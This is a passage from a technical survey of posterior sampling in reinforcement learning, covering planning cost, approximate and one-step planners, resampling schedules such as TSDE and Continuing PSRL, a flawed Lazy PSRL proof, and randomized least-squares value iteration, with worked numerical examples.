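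PSRL's advantage over optimistic algorithms is clearer in structured problems. When the state consists of many components, as on a production line, searching for the most favourable model may be intractable even with a good planner for single models. Osband and Van Roy noted in 2014 that one optimistic algorithm, whose guarantee would have come closer to PSRL's, had no known practical implementation. For continuous states, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2018), in *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, observe that optimistic planning is intractable in general, even where planning for one given model is possible.

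### Models that are too large to solve

Posterior sampling must still solve the sampled model, which can also be infeasible. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Six variables with ten values each give a million states. With 10 actions and 100 steps, computing one plan then takes 10¹⁵ multiplications, or 28 hours per episode on the processor above.

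Even when a sampled model fits in a small table, its value function may need an entry for every joint state. On the production line from an earlier section, a fault in one machine affects its neighbours, then their neighbours, and within a few steps the value of a state can depend on all the machines together.

If states and actions are continuous, the learner cannot list a value for every state in a table. Chowdhury and Gopalan use Gaussian processes as beliefs about the dynamics. Even updating these beliefs takes a lot of computation, because the closed-form posterior requires inverting a matrix with a row for every observation. After 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, the matrix for the rewards alone has 100,000 rows, and a standard inversion takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations. Solving the sampled model is harder still, since the learner would have to find the best action at infinitely many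 states.

Planning takes little computation for some sampled models. For example, if the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and rewards are quadratic, the value function is quadratic at every step, so backward induction only has to update a small matrix. With ten state variables and five action variables, this takes a few thousand multiplications per step.

Papers about larger models usually assume a planning oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that returns the best policy for any model. Chowdhury and Gopalan's version of PSRL simply selects an optimal policy for the sampled model. Their Bayesian regret bound accounts for the episodes the learner needs but not the computation between them. Such a result is useful when a good planner exists, but it doesn't show whether the method is computationally feasible.

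### The regret added by an approximate planner

Osband and Van Roy's 2014 analysis replaces the perfect oracle with an approximate planner. In episode k, the planner must return a policy whose value in the sampled model is within √(H/k) of the best. Over K episodes, these errors add at most 2√(HK) = 2√T to the Bayesian regret.

The planner's error enters the proof only once per episode. Let π_k be the planner's policy in episode k, and suppose its value in the sampled model M_k is within ε_k of the best possible. The previous section split the regret into two parts. The first, V(M*, π*) − V(M_k, π_k), now averages at most ε_k instead of zero. The second compares the value of π_k in M_k and M*, and the confidence-set argument from 2013 bounds it whether or not π_k is optimal.

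In the 1,000-state example, the permitted error is 10 in the first episode, out of a maximum reward of 100, and falls to 0.01 by episode 1,000,000. This is much stricter than necessary. The minimax rate is √(SAHT), or 1,000√T here, so planning errors 1,000 times larger would add regret of only the same order. At episode 1,000,000, an error of 10 would be acceptable.

The planning error must eventually shrink. A constant error of 1 per episode adds regret proportional to K, which overtakes the minimax rate after 100 million episodes. The planner also needs a known error bound for the models the learner samples, which is harder to achieve in practice. A heuristic that looks ten steps ahead works well on many problems, but it finds no reward on a chain where the only reward comes after 100 correct moves.

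### Planning one step ahead

Efroni and colleagues avoid full planning in a different way. Their method stores a value for every state and step, and improves these values only at the states the learner visits. It builds on real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), a 1995 method for solving a known model while acting in it. RTDP starts with the highest possible values, so a state with three steps left gets the value 3. At each step, the learner does the following:

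1. Compute a Q-value for each action in the current state, using the stored values of the next states.
2. Take the action with the highest Q-value.
3. Store that Q-value as the new value of the current state and step.

The three-state environment from the first section shows how the values decrease. The next table gives the learner's Q-values in state 1 at step 1 when it knows that "advance" succeeds with probability 0.8. The table covers the case where every attempt in these episodes happens to succeed and the learner advances when two actions tie.

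| Episode | Q-value of staying | Q-value of advancing | Action at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.00 | stay |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.82 | advance |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.02 | stay |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 | advance |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | stay |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.68 | advance |

In episode 1, staying looks better only because the learner has not yet found out how little state 1 is worth later on. Each visit lowers the overestimate. By episode 6, both Q-values are exact, and the learner advances from then on, having lost about 1.4 in total.

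The regret bound depends on the stored values never rising and never falling below the true optimal values. Efroni and colleagues proved that the gap between the stored value at the start of an episode and the actual value of the learner's policy equals the expected total decrease in stored values during that episode. So an episode with high regret must have a large expected decrease in stored values. There are SH stored values, and each can fall by at most H, so the expected regret is at most SH² over any number of episodes.

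If the learner doesn't know the model, it uses the observed frequencies with an optimistic adjustment, and keeps the smaller of the old stored value and the new one. The regret then comes from the decrease in stored values, which again adds about SH² up to logarithms, and from the error in the estimated model, which full planning has as well. Efroni and colleagues applied this to UCRL2 and EULER without changing the leading term of either regret bound. The table compares the computation required, assuming fixed dynamics and ignoring constants and logarithms.

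| Method | Multiplications per episode | In the example | Leading regret term |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL | S²AH | 1 billion | √(HSAT), Bayesian |
| UCRL2 | S²AH | 1 billion | HS√(AT), worst-case |
| EULER | S²AH | 1 billion | √(HSAT), worst-case |
| EULER, one step ahead | SAH | 1 million | √(HSAT), worst-case |
| Q-learning with bonuses (2018) | AH | 1,000 | H√(HSAT), worst-case |

One-step planning reduces computation by a factor of S because the learner updates one state at each step instead of all 1,000. It must still store the estimated model, which has 10 million entries in the example. Q-learning uses no model and needs even less computation, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of H.

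The bound for one-step EULER also has lower-order terms of S²AH² and S^(3/2)AH^(5/2), which come to about 130 billion in the example and make the bound uninformative for the first 1.3 billion episodes. One-step planning accounts for little of this, since it adds only an SH² term of 10 million. In simulations on a chain of 25 states and a 5 × 5 grid, averaged over five runs, one-step planning performed almost as well as full planning. These environments are much smaller than those in which the reduced computation would matter.

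### One-step planning with posterior samples

The proof for this method does not carry over to a version of PSRL that draws only the rows for the current state and uses stored values for the rest. The proof relies on stored values that are at least as high as the true ones and never increase, but a sampled value is often below the true one, and a new sample can be higher than the last. Keeping the smaller of the old and new values would prevent increases, but it would also make the learner pessimistic. The lowest of 100 independent Gaussian draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and a good action with such a low value might never be tried again.

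The Bayesian proof also fails. The stored values would come from samples drawn in different episodes, so the learner's policy would not be optimal for any single sampled MDP. The posterior sampling lemma would then no longer relate the policy's predicted value to the true optimal value.

Efroni and colleagues listed Thompson sampling as an open extension of their work. The lazy variant of OPSRL from the previous section has since partly provided that extension, but only by taking the best of many samples for each row. In the 1,000-state example with 10,000 episodes, it needs about 340 samples per row, or 340 million multiplications per episode. That is a third as many multiplications as vanilla PSRL needs for one full plan, and 340 times as many as one-step EULER needs.

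No proof seems to exist for PSRL with a single sample. The nearest result without optimistic selection among models is by Agrawal and colleagues. Their algorithm, PSQL, samples Q-values without needing a model and has a regret bound of order H²√(SAT).

### Planning without a last step

Some tasks have no episodes, so there is no last step to work backwards from. A common approach is to discount future rewards, giving a reward n steps ahead the weight γⁿ for some discount factor γ below 1. Setting γ = 1 − 1/H roughly corresponds to a horizon of H steps, so γ = 0.99 matches the 100-step horizon of the 1,000-state example.

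Value iteration, the simplest planner, starts from any guess of the values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. Each sweep over all states and actions takes S²A multiplications and multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 0.01 can take about 920 sweeps, or 9.2 billion multiplications when S²A is 10 million. Policy iteration computes the exact value of a policy by solving S linear equations, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

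Planning can also take the form of a linear program, which means maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns x(s, a) are the discounted numbers of times that the learner takes action a in state s, and the program is to maximize

Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) · x(s, a)

subject to x(s, a) ≥ 0 and, for every state s',

Σ_a x(s', a) − γ Σ_{s,a} P(s' | s, a) · x(s, a) = 1.

The constraints require the discounted visits to each state to equal one initial visit plus the discounted arrivals from all states, including itself. Suppose there is one state with two actions that give rewards of 0.5 and 0.3, and γ = 0.9. The constraint becomes 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂) = 1, so the discounted visits total ten. The best solution assigns all ten to the first action, for a total discounted reward of 5. In the 1,000-state example, the program has 10,000 unknowns and 1,000 constraints, and the values of the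 states are the dual variables of the constraints.

General methods for linear programs have long run in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations they need could grow with the number of digits in the data. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if that number is bounded by a polynomial in the problem's dimensions alone. Ye (2023), in *Open Questions on the Markov Decision/Game Process*, reviews proofs that policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. The bound on its iterations is of order SA/(1 − γ) × log(S/(1 − γ)), about 12 million in the example, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Ye listed as open whether any algorithm is strongly polynomial for every discount factor. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, report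 that in November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs. This settles Ye's question because a discounted MDP can be written as a linear program.

Other methods are also making exact solutions faster to compute. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) reduces exact optimization to evaluating policies and finding approximately optimal values. Exact solutions help posterior sampling less, because the sampled model is only a guess and, at least in the episodic analysis, small planning errors add little regret. For a learner without episodes, the number of solves matters more, and it depends on how often the learner draws a new model.

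## How long to follow one sample

PSRL draws a model at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. A learner could also redraw more often, to use its newest data at once, or less often, to plan less. If the environment never resets, there are no episodes, so the designer has to choose when to redraw.

### Redrawing at every step

Drawing a new model at every step requires more planning than drawing one per episode. The learner uses only one action from each model, but the value of that action depends on all the remaining steps, so the learner must solve each new model from the last step back to the current one. In the 1,000-state example, a learner that plans once per episode works back through 100 steps, which takes a billion multiplications. One that redraws at every step works back through 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 steps, which takes about 50 billion. On the processor from the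 previous section, that is five seconds per episode instead of a tenth of a second.

Resampling within an episode requires more planning but uses little new information. If the prior treats the rows of the transition matrix as independent, each transition changes the learner's beliefs about only one row. If the dynamics also change from step to step and the prior treats the steps as independent, the learner's observations during an episode give it no information about the rest of that episode. Successive sampled models therefore differ mostly because of the randomness of sampling.

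These random differences can also ruin exploration. Some information lies many steps away, and a learner reaches it only by sticking to a plan. Researchers call this deep exploration. Russo and colleagues illustrate it with a chain of 2N + 1 states. The learner starts in the middle, moves one state left or right at each step, and has N steps per episode. It knows that exactly one end gives a reward, say 1, and that each end is equally likely to be that one.

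PSRL draws a model in which, for instance, the reward is on the right. The agent walks right for N steps and finds either the reward or an empty end. Either outcome reveals where the reward is, so the total expected regret is 1/2, however many episodes follow.

A learner that redraws at every step stays undecided until it reaches an end, so each move is equally likely to go in either direction. It reaches an end only if all N moves go the same way, which has probability 2^(1−N) because the first move can go in either direction and the others must match it. For N = 10 this is 1/512, or about 0.2%, so the learner needs 512 episodes on average to reach an end for the first time. For N = 20 it needs more than 500,000.

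The calculation assumes that the learner heads for the end its latest sample favours, even if it can no longer get there in time. If the learner instead tosses a coin whenever no reward is within reach, the probability for N = 10 rises to 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%, but still shrinks exponentially as the chain grows.

Both learners move right from any given state with the probability that moving right is best, but they differ in how their choices are related across states. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) formally describes Thompson sampling as drawing a whole policy from the joint distribution over which actions are optimal. In the chain, if moving right is best in the middle, it is best everywhere, and independent draws lose this connection.

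Russo and colleagues simulated both schedules on the chain. With a prior that matched the problem, the results followed the argument above. With a uniform Dirichlet prior over transitions and a Gaussian prior over rewards, redrawing at every step did less badly but was still the worse schedule, and the gap widened as the chain grew. These results are for sampling whole models. Redrawing Q-values at every step can work, as a later section discusses, because a Q-value already reflects everything that may follow an action.

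### Keeping a sample too long

Now suppose the episodes on the ten-step chain last 1,000 steps, and the rewarding end gives a reward of 1 for every step spent there. Half the time, PSRL first walks to the empty end. It arrives after ten steps and finds no reward, but it keeps its sample and so stays there for the other 990. If it drew a new sample on arrival, it would cross to the other end in 20 steps.

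A good schedule keeps a sample long enough to test it and drops it soon afterwards. When episodes are short, the end of an episode is usually a reasonable time to drop the sample.

### Environments that never reset

Without episodes, the regret after T steps is Tλ* minus the reward the learner has collected, where λ* is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy achieves.

No learner can keep this regret low in every environment. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives an example in which the first action leads irreversibly to one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. If the learner can't tell which action leads where, its expected regret over T steps is T/2, whatever it does.

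To exclude such traps, most of the theory assumes that the MDP is weakly communicating. This means that its states fall into two groups. Within the first group, the learner can get from any state to any other under some policy. The second group, which may be empty, contains the states that the learner eventually leaves for good under every policy.

The bounds also depend on the span of the MDP, which is the largest difference in total long-run reward between two starting states when the learner acts optimally. If the ten-step chain never resets, the worst starting state is the empty end. The learner needs 20 steps to cross from there and misses a reward of 1 at each step, so the span is 20.

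A simple schedule is to divide time into fixed-length blocks and treat each block as an episode. Osband and Van Roy point out that if the blocks are too short, the learner may never find the best policy, and if they are too long, it keeps following outdated policies. They also note that every change of policy can lose some reward, so changing at regular intervals can add regret proportional to T. If each change loses 5 units of reward on average, blocks of 100 steps add T/20 to the regret, no matter how much the learner knows. Fixed blocks still make sense where the task has a natural length, such as a day for a power plant.

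Another schedule draws a new sample whenever the learner returns to a chosen state. This suits environments where every policy keeps returning to that state, but such a state is hard to identify when the environment is unknown.

### General environments and the effective horizon

Some researchers have studied posterior sampling in environments that need not be MDPs at all, where the next observation can depend on the entire history. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, proposed a rule that draws a new hypothesis at every step. They proved that the learner's action probabilities converge to those of the best policy for the true environment, under three conditions:

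- The set of hypotheses is finite.
- The evidence against each hypothesis does not vary too much from run to run.
- If the learner can't tell two hypotheses apart while it follows the best policy for one of them, both must recommend the same actions.

The proof must cover hypotheses that differ only in a distant region, which the learner reaches only by following one policy for long enough. If the learner chooses a policy with at least a fixed probability ξ at every step, it will eventually follow that policy for any given number of steps in a row, and the proof relies on this. But a run of n steps may have a probability of only ξⁿ. With ξ = 1/2 and n = 10, this is 1 in 1,024, the probability of ten moves to the right in the chain. The learner can therefore converge in the limit and still explore extremely slowly.

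In *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024) proved a much stronger result for a learner that draws a new sample at every step. Its expected future loss shrinks to zero exponentially fast. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate models and, among other conditions, that any state can follow any other in a single step. The chain doesn't meet this last condition, because its ends are ten steps from the middle. When that condition holds, the learner doesn't have to keep to a plan to reach a particular state.

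Strens suggested in 2000 that the learner should keep a sample for about as many steps as it needs to plan ahead. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a precise rule for discounted rewards. The learner draws an environment, follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which less than a fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is 459 steps. The rule shrinks ε towards zero over time.

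Leike and colleagues proved that if the prior covers a countable set of environments, the expected gap between the learner's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment with positive prior probability. The regret per step also goes to zero if the learner can recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some further conditions. The proof gives no rate for either result. A learner that falls into a trap can still meet the first guarantee, because once it is stuck, all actions are equally good and its policy counts as optimal.

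Leike and colleagues also describe an environment in which keeping one sample repeatedly loses reward. One action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Playing the other action twice in a row gives nothing, but the learner can never rule out that doing so will open a path to a reward of 1 from some later time. Occasionally it samples a model in which the path is open. It then plays the second action once and, because it keeps its sample, plays it again, although switching back to the first would be better. These losses become rarer but never stop. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new sample at every step could avoid them, under strong assumptions about the discounting.

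### An error in an early regret proof

In 2015, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári published a regret bound for Lazy PSRL, a version of PSRL for environments without episodes. Lazy PSRL uses a doubling rule to decide when to draw a new sample, so the time between draws is random. The rule is similar to those of optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2, which keep a policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

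Osband and Van Roy found a mistake in the proof. By the posterior sampling lemma, when the learner draws a model, the best average reward in that model, λ_k, has the same expected value as the true λ*. The proof applied this equality at every later step too, as if λ_k and λ* still had the same expected value after both were multiplied by the length of the interval. They may not, because the length can depend on the true environment.

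The counterexample has one state and one action, whose reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The learner keeps its sample until it receives a reward of 1 or 1,000 steps have passed. The four combinations of true and sampled reward are equally likely.

| True reward | Sampled reward | Length | (True − sampled) × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
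| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average | | | −249.75 |

The proof would require the average in the last column to be zero. If the interval instead ended at the first missing reward, the average would be +249.75, and a proof that drops this term would understate the regret.

Optimistic algorithms don't have this problem. Their estimate of the average reward is at least λ* in almost every interval, so the difference is at most zero however long the interval is. Osband and Van Roy recommended treating the Lazy PSRL theorem as a conjecture. The error in Agrawal and Jia's 2017 proof, described earlier, was different.

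### Growing intervals and doubled visits

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, avoided the mistake by adding a second rule for when to redraw. Their algorithm, Thompson sampling with dynamic episodes (TSDE), works as follows:

1. Draw a model from the posterior and find the policy with the highest average reward in it.
2. Follow this policy and update the posterior after every step.
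3. Return to step 1 when the current interval is one step longer than the previous one, or when the total number of visits to some state-action pair has more than doubled since the last draw.

The learner needs to know neither T nor the span. The analysis assumes known rewards and a prior that allows only weakly communicating MDPs whose span is at most some number B. (The paper writes H for this number.) The Bayesian regret is then at most

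(B + 1)√(2SAT log T) + 49BS√(AT log(AT)),

which is of order BS√(AT) up to logarithms.

The proof uses costs, defined as 1 minus the reward. Let J_k be the lowest average cost in the model sampled for interval k, and L_k the length of the interval. Since L_k is at most L_{k−1} + 1 and costs are never negative, L_k·J_k is at most (L_{k−1} + 1)·J_k. The learner knows L_{k−1} before it samples the model, so the proof can use the posterior sampling lemma to replace J_k with the lowest average cost in the true model. This overcounts by at most 1 per interval. Each change of policy adds at most B, and the errors in the sampled model add the second term of the bound, as in the 2013 analysis of PSRL.

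The first two contributions grow with the number of intervals, so the learner must not redraw too often. Without the visit rule, the interval lengths would be 2, 3, 4 and so on, and K intervals would cover about K²/2 steps. The visit rule cuts an interval short at most SA log₂ T times, and after each cut the lengths grow again from a lower value. The two rules together give at most √(2SAT log₂ T) intervals, each requiring one plan.

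The plans may also be approximate. Interval k has at most k + 1 steps, so if the planner's error in that interval is at most 1/(k + 1) per step, it adds at most 1 to the regret. Over all intervals, the errors add at most √(2SAT log T).

The constants make the bound weak in practice. For the ten-step chain, with 21 states, two actions and a span of 20, it drops below the trivial limit of T only after about 20 billion steps. The method learned much faster in simulations. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on RiverSwim, a six-state chain in which the learner has to swim against a current to reach the best state. Over 500 runs of 100,000 steps each, the method had much lower regret than UCRL2 and Lazy PSRL. Since Lazy PSRL also uses a doubling rule, they attribute the improvement to the limit on interval growth.

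*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* adapts the method to environments with a countably infinite number of states, such as a queue of unlimited length.

### Redrawing at random

Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) proposed a simpler schedule, Continuing PSRL, in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*. The learner chooses a discount factor γ. At every step, it draws a new model with probability 1 − γ and otherwise keeps the current one. After each draw, it computes the policy with the highest discounted reward in the sampled model.

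The agent follows a sample for at least n more steps with probability γⁿ, which is also the weight that discounting gives to a reward n steps ahead. The expected undiscounted reward between two draws therefore equals the discounted value of the policy.

The random schedule also makes the proof easier. Since coin tosses determine the length of an interval, the length doesn't depend on the true environment or on the sample, and the problem in the counterexample can't arise. Up to constants and logarithms, the Bayesian regret is at most

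(1 − γ)Tτ + τS√(AT) + SA/(1 − γ).

τ limits how far the total reward of the best policy can stray from its long-run average. Xu and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the span. Redrawing often increases the first term, which is the regret from changing policies, while redrawing rarely increases the last term, because the learner then acts on outdated counts. With γ = 1 − √(SA/T), both terms are smaller than the middle one, so the regret is of order τS√(AT), the same as for TSDE.

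If γ stays fixed, the first term grows in proportion to T, so γ must be closer to 1 in longer runs. If T is unknown, the learner can set γ separately for steps 1,024 to 2,047, steps 2,048 to 4,095, and so on, using the end of each range in place of T.

Both bounds are well above the lower bound of √(DSAT), where D is the diameter. If the span is close to D, the gap is a factor of about √(DS). Goo and Hong's minimax result covers only environments with resets.

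### How many plans each schedule needs

The table compares the schedules over a billion steps, with 1,000 states and 10 actions.

| When the learner redraws | Plans in T steps | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | T | 1 billion |
| Every 100 steps | T/100 | 10 million |
| Intervals outgrow the last one or visits double (TSDE) | between about √(2T) and √(2SAT log₂ T) | 45,000 to 24 million |
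| At random (Continuing PSRL) | about √(SAT) on average | 3.2 million |
| Only when visits double, as in UCRL2 | at most SA log₂ T | 300,000 |

With Continuing PSRL, the designer knows the expected number of plans in advance, while with TSDE the number depends on how often the visit rule cuts intervals short. In both cases, the share of steps that require a plan shrinks like 1/√T.

Planning less often does not always reduce computation. In the example, Continuing PSRL keeps each model for 316 steps on average, so γ is about 0.997. Value iteration from scratch then takes about 3,300 sweeps to reduce an error of 316 to 0.01, an average of about ten sweeps per step. A larger γ doesn't help much, because the number of sweeps per plan rises about as fast as the number of plans falls. To reduce the total, the learner has to make planning more efficient, for instance by starting from the values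 of the previous plan.

Doubling the time between successive draws reduces planning further, to about 30 plans in a billion steps. Theocharous and colleagues analysed this schedule in 2018, but Xu and colleagues point out that without the technical assumptions in that analysis, the regret bound grows in proportion to T. In Xu and colleagues' simulations on RiverSwim, averaged over 50 runs, the schedule did much worse than Continuing PSRL, which performed about as well as TSDE.

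Osband and Van Roy suggested drawing a new model at every step but changing the current model only gradually, for example by mixing 1% of each new draw with 99% of the current model. This should make the policy more consistent between steps, but the learner still has to plan at every step.

The choice between TSDE and Continuing PSRL depends mainly on whether states recur. Counting visits is easy with 1,000 states, but in a very large environment the learner may hardly ever see the same state twice. Because TSDE's visit rule triggers a new draw on the first visit to any state-action pair, the learner would then redraw at almost every step, which is the schedule that fails on the chain.

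Random redrawing requires no counts. Xu and colleagues tested it on a version of RiverSwim that gives the learner a list of features instead of the state's number. Their learner kept several neural networks that estimate Q-values and had a 1% chance at each step of switching to a randomly chosen one. Its average regret per step fell over time, while that of a single network with ε-greedy exploration did not.

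## Sampling a value function instead of a model

Planning takes a lot of computation because the learner has to compute a value for every state of the sampled model. If it sampled a value function directly, it would need no model and could act on the sampled Q-values at once. Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) proposed a practical way to do this, called randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*.

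### The algorithm

RLSVI describes each state-action pair by a list of d numbers, its features φ_h(s, a). It approximates the Q-value by a weighted sum of these features, φ_h(s, a)·θ_h, with a separate list of weights θ_h for each step. In Tetris, for example, the features can be the heights of the columns and the number of holes.

At the start of each episode, the learner samples the weights, beginning with the last step and working back. At step h it does the following:

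1. For every earlier episode, take the state s, action a, reward r and next state s' recorded at step h, and compute the target r + max_{a'} φ_{h+1}(s', a')·θ̃_{h+1}. Here θ̃_{h+1} are the weights it has just sampled for the next step. At step H, the target is just r.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each target.
3. Draw a list of weights θ⁰ from the prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ₀² for each weight.
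4. Choose the weights θ̃_h that minimize (1/σ²) × Σ (noisy target − φ_h(s, a)·θ)² + (1/σ₀²) × ‖θ − θ⁰‖², where the sum runs over the records.

During the episode, the learner always takes the action with the largest sampled Q-value, φ_h(s, a)·θ̃_h.

Steps 2 to 4 are a way of sampling from a posterior. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows that in ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise, the weights fitted to data with added noise have exactly the same distribution as a draw from the Bayesian posterior. The 2014 version of RLSVI draws from that Gaussian directly. Adding noise to the data is more flexible because it works with any method that fits Q-values to data, including neural networks. The learned priors of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, enter the algorithm at step 3.

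### One regression by hand

In the three-state environment, let the features for "advance" be the constant 1 and the number of steps from state 1 to the current state, which gives (1, 0) in state 1, (1, 1) in state 2 and (1, 2) in state 3. The action "stay" has its own two weights, so the learner can fit it separately. Let σ² = σ₀² = 1.

Suppose the learner has advanced three times at step 2, and the regression for step 3 has given sampled values of 0.2, 0.1 and 1.1 to the three states.

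| State | Reward | Next state | Target | Noise | Noisy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.1 | +0.4 | 1.5 |

Let the prior draw be θ⁰ = (0.1, 0.6). Setting the derivatives of the sum in step 4 to zero gives two equations:

4θ₁ + θ₂ = 2.1 and θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 2.1.

The right-hand side of the first equation is the sum of the noisy targets plus 0.1. Only the record from state 2 contributes to the second equation, so its right-hand side is 1.5 + 0.6. The solution is θ₁ = 0.3 and θ₂ = 0.9. The next table compares this sample with the distribution it comes from.

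| Q-value of advancing at step 2 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This sample | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| Average over the noise | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.41 |
| True value | 0.02 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

The learner has no record of advancing from state 3, but the features let it extrapolate from the other two states. The spread is largest at state 3, so the sampled values vary most there between episodes. The usefulness of the extrapolation depends on the features. With these two features, the Q-values must lie on a straight line, but the true Q-values are not quite linear.

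### What RLSVI does not have to compute

RLSVI evaluates Q-values only at the next states in its records, without sampling next-state probabilities or sweeping over all states. Its computation therefore grows with the number of weights, the number of records and the time it takes to compare actions, but not with the number of states.

In the earlier example with a million states, 10 actions and 100 steps, computing one plan takes 28 hours. With 50 features, RLSVI uses about 500 million multiplications to plan for episode 10,000, which take a twentieth of a second. Most of them go into recomputing the targets, because the sampled weights for the next step change in every episode.

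Every new episode adds records, so the work per episode keeps growing. In this example, the computation for episode 1,000,000 takes five seconds, and the total up to that point is about 29 days. One remedy is to keep only recent records. Osband, Van Roy and Wen did this for Tetris, which has more than 2²⁰⁰ states, using 22 features and the latest 100,000 transitions. RLSVI learned faster than the same regression with a tuned ε-greedy schedule.

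Another remedy is ensemble sampling. The learner keeps, say, ten sets of weights, each with its own noisy copy of the data, and picks one set at random for each episode. It can adjust each set gradually as data arrive, instead of refitting it from scratch, but it has only ten samples to choose from at any time. The neural-network learner at the end of the previous section switched between its networks in a similar way.

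### What RLSVI still has to compute

RLSVI still works back through all H steps before every episode. In a tabular MDP, this is the same as planning. Give every state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, and each weight becomes a single Q-value. Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, shows that the algorithm then reduces to three operations:

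1. Estimate the rewards and next-state probabilities from the observed averages and frequencies.
2. Add to each estimated reward a Gaussian draw with variance σ²/(n + 1), where n is the number of visits to that pair at that step.
3. Solve the resulting MDP by backward induction.

So tabular RLSVI is a model-based method. With these features, the learner in the regression above would have a mean of (0.1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.58 for advancing from state 1. For state 3 it would have only the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

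RLSVI still needs less computation than PSRL in large tabular problems. In the example with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, if the dynamics change from step to step, RLSVI draws one Gaussian for each combination of step, state and action, a million in all, whereas PSRL draws a billion Gamma variables. Unlike PSRL with a standard Dirichlet prior, RLSVI also saves computation when each action can lead to only a few next states, because it plans with the observed transition frequencies.

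### How noise passed backward leads to deep exploration

The noise in a Q-value at step h becomes part of the targets at step h − 1, and so on back to the first step. A sampled value therefore reflects uncertainty about both an action's immediate result and everything that may follow it.

Suppose the learner in the three-state environment has tried everything thousands of times except the two actions in state 3 at step 3, which it has never tried. With σ² = 1, the noise is negligible everywhere else. Let w be the larger of the two sampled values in state 3. If w is positive, advancing from state 2 at step 2 is worth 0.8w, so advancing from state 1 at step 1 is worth 0.64w + 0.04. Staying is worth 0.3, so the learner sets out for state 3 whenever w exceeds about 0.41, which happens in 57% of episodes. It also keeps going at step 2, because it is still using the same w.

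If state 3 turned out to give no reward, the noise there would shrink. After 100 tries of each action, the learner would head for it only about once in 20,000 episodes.

Osband, Van Roy and Wen tested RLSVI on a chain of 50 states with 49 steps per episode, where only the far end gives a reward and moving right sometimes fails. RLSVI with ten features learned the best policy in roughly 500 episodes. An agent using the same regression with ε-greedy exploration moves at random until it first finds the reward, which takes at least 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion, episodes on average. The comparison somewhat favors RLSVI, because the researchers constructed the features so that some choice of weights gives the true Q-values exactly. On a shorter chain, they used noisy copies of the true Q-values as features, and RLSVI still worked with moderate noise but failed when the noise was large.

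If the dynamics are the same at every step, the learner can pool its records and use all of them in each of the H regressions. Osband and colleagues point out that it should then also use the same noise in each regression. If the agent can spend ten steps repeating an action it has hardly tried, fresh noise at each step would partly cancel, and the learner would be less likely to be optimistic enough to try the action.

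Osband, Van Roy and Wen found that a large noise scale σ slows learning, while in random environments a value that is too small may make the learner settle on a policy too early. The noise in their chain test had a standard deviation of 0.1, although their theorem for the tabular case would require about 49 for a chain of that length.

### Regret bounds in tabular MDPs

That theorem bounds Bayesian regret under independent Dirichlet priors, for dynamics that may change from step to step. The proof shows that the sampled Q-values are stochastically optimistic for the true ones. By the Gaussian comparison described earlier for PSRL, next-state values of up to H require a variance of H²/n. The reward adds at most 1/n, so noise with σ² above H² + 1 is enough. Optimism at one step carries over to the previous step because the maximum over actions is a convex, increasing function.

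The resulting bound is H√(HSAT), a factor of √H above the minimax rate. The 2017 paper proves the same rate but writes it as H√(SAT), because its S counts the same state at different steps as different states.

Russo removed the prior by fixing an arbitrary MDP and showing that the sampled value of the initial state is at least the true one in a constant share of episodes. This takes a lot of noise. In the estimated model, the path of the best policy may be spread over S states at each of H steps. The estimation errors at these SH places can all have the same sign and add up, while independent noise terms partly cancel. To outweigh the errors, each noise term must be about √(SH) times as large as a single error. Russo's theorem sets the noise variance to

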